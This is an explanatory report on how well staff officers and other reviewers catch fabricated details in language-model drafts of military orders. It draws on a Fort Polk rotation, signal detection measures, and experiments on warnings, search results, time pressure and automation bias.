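# Human Checking of Language Model Outputs Under Military Time Pressure

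## What a headquarters asks its reviewers to catch

Human checking of language model outputs means having a person read a model's draft and approve, correct or reject it before anyone relies on it. It matters in military work because staffs and intelligence analysts now use these models to draft orders, estimates and reports, while the rules still hold a person answerable for the contents. That person is the reviewer, usually an analyst or a staff officer. The reviewer most needs to catch fabrication, which is content presented as fact that neither the model's sources nor the world support. Many writers call this hallucination. Reviewers also have to work at the headquarters' tempo, the pace at which it must produce decisions and documents, which the enemy partly sets in a war.

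### Why fluent text can be false

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing so that it can estimate which fragment of text is likely to come next. When a user types a request, the program computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training steers the answers towards what people find useful, and many products add a search engine or a calculator, but the model still produces its prose one probable fragment at a time.

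Nothing in that loop checks the finished sentence against the facts. Suppose a draft order needs the name of a phase line, a line on the map that commanders use to control an advance. These names follow conventions, so a model can supply one in the right style whether or not the higher headquarters ever drew the line. The model produces grammar and format from the same statistics as the content, so a false claim looks just like the true ones around it.

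Language models are known to be unreliable with numbers. Jensen and Tadross (2023), in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, described an early trial at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting and warned that models tended to struggle with distances and counting. They also recalled a well-written quarterly report for Tesla in which a model had included random profit figures. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, reported that models computed and reasoned about geography unreliably in experiments at the US Army War College, where at least one game in 2025 used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Developers have since released newer models, so it is unclear how much of this weakness remains.

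The usual remedy for hallucinations is to give the model documents to work from. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, the Pentagon promoted its version of Google's Gemini partly by saying that stored search results anchor its answers and so prevent hallucinations. This helps only partly, because the model still writes the sentences. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), an instructor's account of an exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College, warns that plausible errors persist even in systems that staff have loaded with doctrine and structured data.

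### From draft to signed order

A brigade has a few thousand soldiers, with a division above it and battalions and companies below. Its commander decides what the brigade will do and what risks it will take. The staff (sections for intelligence, operations, fires, engineering, supply and so on) turns those decisions into documents others can act on. The main one is the operations order, which has five standard paragraphs and usually comes with timelines and a matrix showing who does what and when. A shorter warning order goes out first so that the battalions can start preparing.

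Typically a planner writes the draft, each section chief reads their own section's part, the operations officer or the executive officer makes sure the parts fit together, and the commander approves and signs. These reviewers read for different things. A fires chief, for example, will go over the firing positions closely but may barely glance at the march table.

The time pressure comes from the one-third/two-thirds rule, under which a headquarters may use one-third of the available planning time and leaves the rest to its subordinate units. A brigade order that takes 23 hours to produce therefore fits the rule if the brigade has at least 69 hours in all, which leaves 46 for the units below. A battalion that applies the same rule to its 46 hours gets about 15 for its own planning. Time that the brigade spends on checking comes out of its own 23 hours or, if the order goes out late, out of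 the time its battalions have to plan and rehearse. An error that reviewers miss also does harm that errors in most office documents do not, since every staff below starts building its own order on it.

### The Fort Polk rotation

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used models in this process during a rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where units fight a live opposing force in a simulated campaign. Three captains from its staff described the experience in *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), which the Modern War Institute at West Point published in April. They report that the brigade produced three complete operations orders in roughly 23 hours each, which they judged faster than most brigade staffs manage there.

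When the division's order arrived, the staff fed it to a tool that pulled out stated and implied tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. A complete warning order reached the battalions within an hour. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), the brigade's commander, Col. Ryan Bell, evidently speaking of the same rotation, said it took under half an hour. A second tool produced a structured first draft of the mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the order requires of it.

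The step the captains thought most important came in the twelfth hour of one planning cycle. The lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, covering terrain, routes, phase lines, objectives and contingencies, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. A tool transcribed the discussion, and thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the brigade order in the correct format. Models then helped with the timelines and matrices, which a staff otherwise has to rework by hand whenever the plan changes. The executive officer also used a tool to generate awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what happens to the fire plan if the main effort breaches half an hour early.

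The staff did not use a model to devise courses of action (the alternative plans a commander chooses from), set the commander's intent, accept risk, authorize fires or sign orders. The captains attribute this to the nature of command. Bell gave a more technical reason, that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space."

Over the planning cycle the captains saw four sorts of error in the drafts:

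- wrong unit designations
- inverted phase lines
- names for control measures (the lines, points and areas that coordinate units on a map) that sounded right but did not exist in the original order
- time-distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes

The captains write that any one of these errors could have led to friendly fire, a missed linkup or a breakdown in timing if a subordinate unit had acted on it. The section chiefs caught the errors, and the captains credit training and discipline rather than luck. They now want a named validator for each class of product.

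This is useful testimony about what goes wrong, but much weaker evidence about how well people catch it. The authors served on the staff whose discipline they praise. They list the errors that somebody found, but nobody rechecked the three orders to count the errors that everybody missed. They also give no totals, so we can't tell how common the errors were. The first draft of the defensive order appeared at about hour 13, which left around ten hours before the order was due at hour 23, but how much of that time went to checking is unknown. There is also no comparison with orders written without a language model, in which tired officers also get unit designations wrong.

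The reviewers also already knew much of what the draft order should contain, because it restated a talk the plans officer had given less than an hour before, with the intelligence and fire support officers joining in. A lot of staff work lacks this advantage. In the same brigade, according to Breaking Defense, the intelligence section used AI to process more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days, or about 100 an hour around the clock, which is more than anyone could remember. Length also makes checking harder. In the staff college exercise, where 61 students played a division staff for two weeks, Small Wars Journal reports that intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages with a model's help, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three.

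### What it takes to find an error

A careful reviewer can catch some of the errors on the captains' list from the draft alone. For example, a battalion may cross the phase lines in one order in a paragraph and in another order in the timeline. The inverted phase lines at Fort Polk may have been an error of this kind, if the correct sequence appeared elsewhere in the document.

An invented control measure is harder to catch, because it need not contradict anything around it. The reviewer can catch it only by opening the division's order and finding that the name is missing. This is a source check, which means opening the document that a claim rests on and confirming that the draft reports it correctly. A wrong unit designation also needs a source check if the draft repeats it consistently. A single source check may be easy, but an order contains a great many claims, and nothing shows the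 reviewer which ones are fabricated.

Other errors are visible only to someone who knows the subject. A march time can be calculated correctly from the assumed speed and still be an hour out, because the speed is wrong for those vehicles on that road at night. An engineer or a supply officer might sense at once that the figure is wrong, while a reviewer without that background could read every document in the command post and find no reason to object. Wilcox and Metcalf report a similar case from the War College games, in which a model's plan did not account for resource constraints but looked valid at face value, and the players needed thirty minutes to see the flaw.

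Omissions usually belong here as well. In another exercise that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, student strategists wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students did not bring up Taiwan, and it did not appear in the model's output. The lead facilitator noticed the gap, although the text contained no false sentence to mark.

What it takes to catch an error depends partly on who is reading. The plans officer who gave the talk at Fort Polk could recognize a wrong phase line from memory, but a night-shift replacement would have to look it up. In the staff college exercise, one medical service officer with limited experience of targeting and intelligence collection ran the simulated corps headquarters with a model's help, which the article counts as a gain for training. Much of the content was scenario material, so its accuracy mattered less than it would in the field. On a real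 operation, an officer in that position could compare paragraphs and look up sources but would be unlikely to catch errors that take a specialist to see.

### Measuring the reviewer

Researchers who study checking use a few simple quantities, illustrated here with an invented example. A claim is one statement that a reviewer can check separately, such as a unit name, a time, a quotation or a source. Suppose a draft order contains 200 claims and 10 of them are false. The prevalence, the share of claims that are false, is 5 percent. If the reviewer marks 7 of the 10 false claims as false, the detection rate is 70 percent. If the reviewer also marks 19 of the 190 true claims as false, the false alarm rate is 10 percent. The staff then has to investigate 26 marked claims, 7 of which are false, and the 3 false claims the reviewer missed go out to the battalions.

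The detection rate and the false-alarm rate have to be reported together, because a reviewer who marks every claim has a perfect detection rate but is no use. The Fort Polk account gives neither rate, nor the prevalence of false claims. It describes some of the false claims that reviewers marked, but a detection rate also requires the number they missed.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It differs from ignorance because a biased reviewer may have the knowledge and documents to find an error but not use them. For example, one team member at the War College defended the flawed plan even after the team had realized it would not work, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think that reliance on the model delayed the correction and nearly made the team lose the game. They rightly call their evidence anecdotal,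 since it consists of one remark in one game in July 2025.

### How widely the military uses these models

Most American military users reach commercial models through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of the other two models on 31 August 2026. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified material, and the Pentagon intends its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

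The portal grew quickly at first, passing one million users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* (the department's name under the current administration), and 1.6 million within six, according to a later release (Department of War, 2026). On 22 September 2026, James Mazol, a senior research official, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes him as saying that there were roughly 80,000 generative AI users when the administration took office.

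A day later the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a figure of up to 2 million people a week, MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported. The two figures cannot both be right for the same date, because a weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever logged on. Mazol may have been repeating an older total, since Fortune (2026) had published the same 1.7 million figure on 1 September, so 1.7 million is the safer number to use.

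Mazol also said that the department would extend the models to its secret and top secret networks, where more of the operational planning and intelligence work takes place. Other armed forces are also adopting language models, though on a smaller scale, judging by public figures. Inc. Russia, citing the newspaper Kommersant, reported that over 2,000 staff of the Russian defence ministry can use the ministry's in-house model to search and summarize regulations and prepare briefing notes. None of these figures show how many people use the models for operations orders rather than for routine paperwork such as travel forms. BGR reported that early GenAI.mil users mostly praised it for memos, slides and award packages, so the number of people who review machine-drafted orders under time pressure is probably far below 1.7 million, but no public figure for it has appeared.

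## How often people notice errors in language model text

The experiments closest to a staff's review have mostly used online volunteers, students and doctors to look for errors in machine-written text. Several report an average rating or a single accuracy figure instead of the detection rate and false alarm rate a headquarters would want. Interpreting these results properly requires a way to separate people's skill at distinguishing true and false claims from their general tendency to call claims false.

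### Skill and suspicion

Signal detection theory assumes that every claim gives the reader some impression of wrongness. False claims give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, since some true claims look odd and some false ones look fine. The reader marks every claim whose impression exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version of the theory, the strength of the impressions within each group follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the two curves have the same width.

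Two numbers then describe the reader. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the centres. Both come from the detection rate, which the theory calls the hit rate, and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

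The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. A reader with a d′ of 0 marks true and false claims equally often and so has no skill at telling them apart. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to mark claims, and a negative c means the reader marks them readily.

A reviewer who marks 60 percent of the false claims and 20 percent of the true ones has a d′ of about 1.10 and a c of about 0.29, since z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842. If the headquarters then puts a warning about possible errors on every draft, the reviewer might mark 80 percent of the false claims. If the reviewer now also marks 40 percent of the true claims, d′ is still 1.10 and only c has changed, to −0.29. The reviewer is marking more claims of both kinds but is no better at telling true from false. If the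 reviewer still marks only 20 percent of the true claims, d′ has risen to 1.68, which means the reviewer has become better at telling them apart.

In a draft with 190 true claims and 10 false ones, a reviewer who is better at telling them apart and one who is merely more suspicious both catch eight errors, but the suspicious reviewer also sends the staff to investigate 76 true claims instead of 38.

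### What a general warning does

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested such a warning on text from GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI has long since replaced. They picked 54 questions from a public test set, leaving out polarizing and obscure subjects, and had the model write three answers to each: one correct, one with subtle fabrications and one with glaring fabrications. For one question, the correct answer was "white", the subtle fabrication was a pale violet hue, and the glaring one was neon green, with an added claim that space agencies were keeping the secret.

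The 419 participants were American adults from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid volunteers. Each rated 18 answers for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. Six answers were correct, six slightly false and six grossly false. About half the participants saw a note with every answer saying that the answer might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

Without the warning, readers rated correct answers 3.98 on average, slightly false ones 3.29 and grossly false ones 2.56. With the warning, the averages were 4.00, 3.13 and 2.30. The warning seems to have helped readers tell correct answers from false ones, since general suspicion would have lowered the ratings of correct answers too. By contrast, Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study of news in which warnings also reduced trust in authentic stories.

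The improvement was small, though. The warning lowered the rating of slightly false answers by 0.16 points, whereas readers without the warning already rated them 0.69 points below the correct ones. Even with the warning, the average slightly false answer scored above the middle of the scale. A general warning probably couldn't do much more, because it appears on every answer and contains no information about any particular one. It can only prompt readers to think harder about what they already know. These participants also saw the warning for about a quarter of an hour, while a staff officer would see it every working day and might well stop reading it.

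These averages are not enough to calculate d′. A mean of 3.29 could come from readers who gave mostly 3s or from readers who split between 1s and 5s, and the two patterns would imply quite different detection rates.

### What search results add

Some of the same researchers later gave readers evidence to check answers against. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 Prolific participants each rated nine answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, two-thirds of which were again false. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. The third group had to run a search themselves, starting from a query the researchers had already typed in.

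The table gives the average accuracy ratings from both experiments, on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Correct answers | Slightly false | Grossly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, 2024: no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| The same experiment: warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Nahar and colleagues, 2025: answers only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| The same experiment: results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
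| The same experiment: own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results helped participants distinguish correct answers from slightly false ones more than the warning had. The gap between their ratings of the two grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 when they saw the results and to 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Only the participants who searched also rated correct answers higher, which roughly corresponds to a lower false alarm rate. This has some practical value for a staff, because every true claim that a reviewer can confirm quickly means one fewer query for someone else.

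The researchers checked the search results and found that about 91 percent of them contained at least one correct answer. Participants could therefore nearly always have spotted the error, but they still rated slightly false answers about 3.4 on average on a five-point scale. They may have skimmed the results. Or they may have noticed the altered detail but given a 3 or a 4 because the rest of the answer was right, which would be a reasonable use of the scale. In that case, the ratings understate how many errors people saw. Partial credit is not suitable for an operations order, because a single wrong start time makes a march table wrong.

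Readers without help also rated the false answers higher in the second experiment than in the first, while correct answers averaged 3.98 both times. Newer models may write more convincing falsehoods. But the researchers also changed the prompts and some of the questions, and each participant read half as many answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants who enjoyed analytical thinking were more confident in their ratings of every kind of answer, but they were more accurate only on the grossly false ones. A section chief who feels sure of a draft may therefore be no better at finding a subtle error in it than a colleague who has doubts.

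### Checking against a source seen seconds earlier

Participants in a third experiment gave yes-or-no judgments, so its results are easier to turn into rates. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded the brain activity of 27 people, mostly students, while they checked descriptions of pictures. Each participant looked at a picture for six seconds, read one sentence about it a word at a time, at three-quarters of a second per word, and then pressed a key to indicate whether the sentence matched the picture. The 120 sentences came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can describe images, and half contained an error that the model had made on its own.

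Participants judged 84.3 percent of the sentences correctly. By type of error, the figures were 90.9 percent for wrong relations between things, 89.3 percent for things that were not in the picture and 86.2 percent for wrong attributes such as a count or an action, but these differences were not statistically reliable. If the figures by type are detection rates for the false sentences, they average about 88 percent, and the overall accuracy implies that participants wrongly rejected about 20 percent of the true sentences. In that case, d′ is about 2.0 and c about −0.2, meaning that participants were fairly good at telling true sentences from false ones and leaned slightly towards rejecting sentences.

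These are good rates, but the conditions were very favourable. Each participant had one sentence to check, had seen the whole source moments before, and knew they would be asked whether the two matched. They still missed roughly one false sentence in eight. The nearest equivalent to these conditions at Fort Polk is the plans officer reading a draft of the order that he had talked through within the hour.

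The brain recordings suggest that people often miss an error because it never seems odd to them, rather than because they consider it and decide to let it pass. When participants correctly recognized an error, the false word drew a stronger response within roughly the first fifth of a second, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as extra attention. False words that participants missed did not draw this response. If people miss errors in staff work for the same reason, telling reviewers to think carefully about anything suspicious would leave many errors undetected.

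### Analysts, doctors and cadets

Some evidence on professionals comes from a study of intelligence analysts, although it concerns images rather than text. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, had 32 analysts distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images, with 2,544 judgments in all. A 30-minute training session raised their overall accuracy by 9 percentage points. Accuracy on the real photographs rose by 14.2 points, which means the false alarm rate fell by the same amount. If about half the images were real, the detection rate for generated ones must have risen by about 4 points. Both rates improved, so the training increased the analysts' sensitivity and did not just make them more trusting.

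Kamali and colleagues note that, before the training, the analysts were no better than the general public at spotting machine-made images. Their experience in weighing intelligence evidently did not carry over by itself. Text is a different problem, because people can learn to look for the visible flaws that generated images often have, but an invented phase line has no such flaws.

Medicine provides evidence on text. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* outlines a cardiology trial by O'Sullivan and colleagues in which nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected heart muscle disease, with and without help from an experimental medical language model. The trial's own report, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, states that the cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of responses, and it concludes that cardiologists overseeing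 the model identify hallucinations most of the time. The 6.5 percent includes only errors they noticed. If the cardiologists caught 80 percent of the affected responses and raised no false alarms, the true share was about 8 percent, and if they caught half it was 13 percent. The cardiologists also found that the model would correct a hallucination when they asked about it, but a doctor has to suspect the error before asking.

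In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, doctors who read summaries of simulated primary care records likewise reported 11 inaccuracies in the machine-written ones. One summary correctly stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication but gave a false reason, that the condition was getting worse. The doctor reading the summary caught the error by going back to the full record, which showed that the treating doctor had increased the dose because the patient was tolerating the drug, and that the repeat blood test had not yet taken place. An intelligence summary could similarly report a battalion's actual move but give a false purpose for it, and a reviewer who confirmed only the move would miss the error.

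Rates were much lower in an experiment that used machine ratings instead of text. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists classified 19.8 percent of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 45.5 percent. When it was right, both groups classified about 80 percent correctly. A radiologist who gives the right answer despite a wrong suggestion has in effect detected an error, so these percentages resemble detection rates. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time, with the evidence directly in front of them.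 The suggestions were simulated and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, so the exact figures may not apply to a real clinic, let alone a command post.

The participants most similar to staff officers were 236 West Point cadets, studied in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as this group did. The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and had better-calibrated trust.

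A simpler explanation for at least part of this difference is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, before any recommendation, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. People who can do a task have less reason to take advice on it, whatever they think of algorithms. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

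The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. Kahn and colleagues regard this as justified confidence, and outside the laboratory it usually would be. In the experiment, however, each recommendation was right or wrong at random, so the description could not help the cadets judge any particular one. They shifted their criterion because of the description alone. A staff told that its new drafting tool has passed extensive tests would probably do the same and mark fewer claims, both correct and incorrect.

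### Looking for errors and merely using the text

In nearly all of these experiments, people knew that their job was to judge whether something was right. An officer checking the text of an order also has to finish the order, and the two tasks compete for time.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, participants could press buttons to like, dislike or share each answer, as on social media, before rating it. The warning, which led people to rate false answers as less accurate, also raised the share of answers they disliked from 27 to 31 percent, but it made no measurable difference to how much they shared. This is limited evidence about military use, because pressing a button in a survey has no consequences and an officer has far more reason to hesitate before forwarding an order.

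In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) studied conditions closer to ordinary work. They watched 16 academic researchers use language models for half an hour on tasks the researchers had already planned, such as exploring literature or summarizing papers. The participants learned only afterwards that the study was about verification. None of those using Gemini clicked the button that checks an answer against web results. This is notable because academics care about sources and have practice in evaluating them, but a group of 16 is too small to give a rate for anyone else.

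Asking users cannot establish how often people notice errors, because users cannot report the errors they missed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 percent of the people surveyed had come across hallucinations and 14 percent were unsure. One of the unsure respondents had not noticed any but could not rule out having been affected. Among those who had come across hallucinations, 58 percent described poor quality as the main sign, which would not help them detect a well-written fabrication.

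Readers looking for problems may also change their standard as they read. *Can Humans Tell* (2026) asked 1,054 people to judge news texts, including whether a person or a machine had written them, and they could not tell the two apart. Recognizing machine-written text is a different skill from finding false claims, and a reviewer who already knows that a model wrote the draft does not need it. But after about 30 texts, accuracy fell and participants answered "fake" more often, so they seem to have become both less skilled and readier to call a text fake. Participants made only about two judgments each on average, so few can have reached 30, and the result needs repeating with people who read at length.

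### From these rates to a staff

These experiments are a more reliable guide to which errors a staff will miss than to how many. In both experiments that compared them, people caught glaring fabrications more easily than slight ones. The mistakes on the Fort Polk captains' list, such as a wrong unit designation or a time that is off by half an hour, are slight because each changes one detail in an otherwise correct passage.

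The rates do not transfer to officers, even if officers are exactly as skilled as the participants. In the picture experiment, readers seem to have caught about 88 percent of the false sentences and wrongly rejected about 20 percent of the true ones. In the 200-claim order, a reviewer working at those rates would catch about nine of the ten errors and query 38 correct claims. An operations officer with a deadline would not tolerate that many unnecessary queries for long. If the reviewer then becomes more reluctant to mark claims, so that only 5 percent of the true ones draw a query, the detection rate drops to about 65 percent at the same d′ of 2.0, and three or four of the ten errors go out to the battalions. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.10, as in the first example, the detection rate drops to 29 percent and about seven errors go out.

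Participants in the experiments faced no penalty for false alarms, so they were free to be suspicious. They also expected errors, because half or two-thirds of what they read was false. A military order drafted by a model should contain a much smaller share of errors, and reviewers who rarely find one have less reason to keep looking.

A headquarters staff might catch more errors than the volunteers did. Officers often know the plan, the ground and the units, while the volunteers had only general knowledge. Several people in a headquarters can also read the same draft. Two reviewers who each catch 65 percent of the errors would together miss about 12 percent if their misses were unrelated. Their misses are probably related, because a control measure with an ordinary name will look fine to both. A second reading also helps only with the claims that both people read, and section chiefs mostly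 read their own parts.

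## What haste and rare errors do to detection

At a fast tempo, a reviewer has less time to check each claim. If models write most of the documents and are fairly accurate, the reviewer also reads long stretches of text with no errors. The reviewer may be working late in a shift, between radio calls and briefings. Each of these conditions can lower the detection rate in a different way, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

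### Less time for each claim

People judge more accurately when they have longer to take in the evidence, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Accuracy rises steeply at first, then levels off once the person has taken in all the evidence. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reviews earlier experiments in which people decided whether two faces matched. They were right about 60 percent of the time when the faces appeared for a fifth of a second, and close to 90 percent when they had two seconds or no limit. In another experiment, even professional face examiners did worse with two seconds than with thirty, so how soon accuracy levels off depends on the task.

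Haste could lower detection by making people less skilled or more reluctant to raise an alarm. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports a simulated screening experiment in which participants judged 90.4 percent of X-ray images correctly under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high pressure. The reported averages imply that the detection rate fell from about 95 to 85 percent, while the false alarm rate rose from about 13 to 17 percent. Sensitivity (d′) therefore fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.0. If people had only become more reluctant, false alarms would have fallen. A staff with the same problem would miss more errors and waste more time on correct claims.

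The trade-off is less smooth for an operations order. A reviewer with an hour for 200 claims has 18 seconds for each, enough to read a claim and compare it with memory but usually not to open the division's order, find the right annex and confirm a control measure. Cutting the time therefore eliminates some source checks rather than making each one slightly worse, and the reviewer has to guess which ones to keep.

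### Deadlines and machine advice

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested how people use AI advice when their time is limited. American volunteers from Prolific prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens using a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a workable but second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. Some volunteers saw the recommendation at once, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a volunteer's answer matched.

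In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with timers on the screen throughout and others with none. Among those who saw the advice at once, overreliance was 41 percent without timers and 59 percent with them, and the time spent per puzzle was 76 seconds without timers and 41 seconds with them. The timer for each puzzle turned red after a minute but kept counting, so it did not force anyone to stop.

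The overall accuracy of volunteers with AI advice hardly changed, however, falling from 77 percent without timers to 74 percent with them. Among volunteers without AI, it fell from 66 to 51 percent. The advice was right often enough to offset most of the effect of time pressure, even though people accepted more of its mistakes. A headquarters that judged its drafting tool by the average quality of its orders could therefore miss a large fall in the share of errors its reviewers catch.

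In the smaller experiment, each of the 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown immediately rose from 51 to 56 percent with the timer, a difference that could easily be chance. This is probably because people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was removed. They took 48 seconds on average to answer in the blocks without timers, compared with 76 seconds for volunteers who never saw one. If staff officers behave similarly, those who learn to skim during a crisis may keep skimming when they have time to read, though five-minute blocks of puzzles are weak evidence for that.

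It also matters whether people see the AI's advice before or after they form their own answer. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues, who always had participants answer before seeing the advice. Giving participants less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. This fits the other result if people under pressure tend to keep the first answer they have, whether it came from the AI or from themselves. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) concluded from two luggage-screening experiments that an aid can reduce the damage from time pressure only if its advice follows the person's own assessment.

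A reviewer who receives a finished draft is in a worse position because they see the machine's answer before forming their own. A section chief could partly remedy this by writing down the start time, the boundaries and the task of each unit before opening the draft. The plans officer at Fort Polk did much the same by talking through the operation first.

### Specialists with a ten-second limit

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which specialists responded somewhat differently to a deadline. The 28 participants, who were pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. In each round, half the images had a ten-second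 countdown.

The researchers counted automation bias whenever someone's estimate moved from the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for a genetic test, to the wrong side after they saw a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7 percent in each condition.

The countdown did increase how far people moved towards the AI. The researchers measured this with a ratio:

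reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Here "own" is the person's first-round estimate, "AI" is the machine's estimate, and "final" is the person's estimate after seeing the machine's. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. At those averages, someone who first said 20 percent and then saw an AI estimate of 40 percent would give final answers of about 30 and 31 percent. Both cross the 25 percent threshold, so the count of automation bias stays the same while the error grows.

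The final estimates were off by an average of 28 points in the 19 cases under the countdown and 19 points in the 19 cases without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but chance could also explain the difference because the cases are few and vary widely. The equal counts are also weak evidence that time pressure doesn't make these cases more frequent, since a rise from 7 to 10 percent could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

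The pathologists may also have held up better than the puzzle solvers because a ten-second limit takes little away from an estimate they normally make at a glance. The alien puzzles took more than a minute to work through, and the timers nearly halved the time people spent on them. Overreliance probably rises most when the deadline leaves no time for the step that would have exposed the error. For an invented control measure, that step is checking the source.

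The pathology staff apparently did not notice the difference. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion analysis, reports average confidence of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, found that people relied on the AI less if they had more professional experience or had been more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident when they could see the AI's estimate relied on it more. An officer's assurance that a rushed review went well is therefore poor evidence.

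Rosbach and colleagues also point out that real deadlines apply to a pile of specimens rather than to each one. The same is true in staff work, where a reviewer can take time from easy paragraphs and spend it on difficult ones. Experiments with a countdown on each item don't allow this, so they may overstate how much time pressure harms a reviewer who knows which paragraphs are difficult.

### National security judgements in nine countries

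The comparison group for the West Point cadets came from a much larger survey, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each person did ten rounds of the same aircraft task as the cadets, and most rounds included a recommendation.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. The recommendations were random, so about half of them must have contradicted the person's first answer, and people switched in a little under half of those disagreements. They were fairly stubborn for a group that had identified only 53 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice. This fits the idea that people in a hurry hold on to an answer they have already given.

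Switching was about 3 percentage points more common in the survey's harder rounds, but the survey cannot show whether time pressure was the cause. Those rounds gave people seven seconds instead of ten, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI switched most often after an AI recommendation. After allowing for other differences, the estimated rate was 25 percent for this group, 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust a system before they have learned its limits. If so, a short introductory course could leave officers more trusting than no course at all. Switching was not always a mistake, though, because half the recommendations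 were correct.

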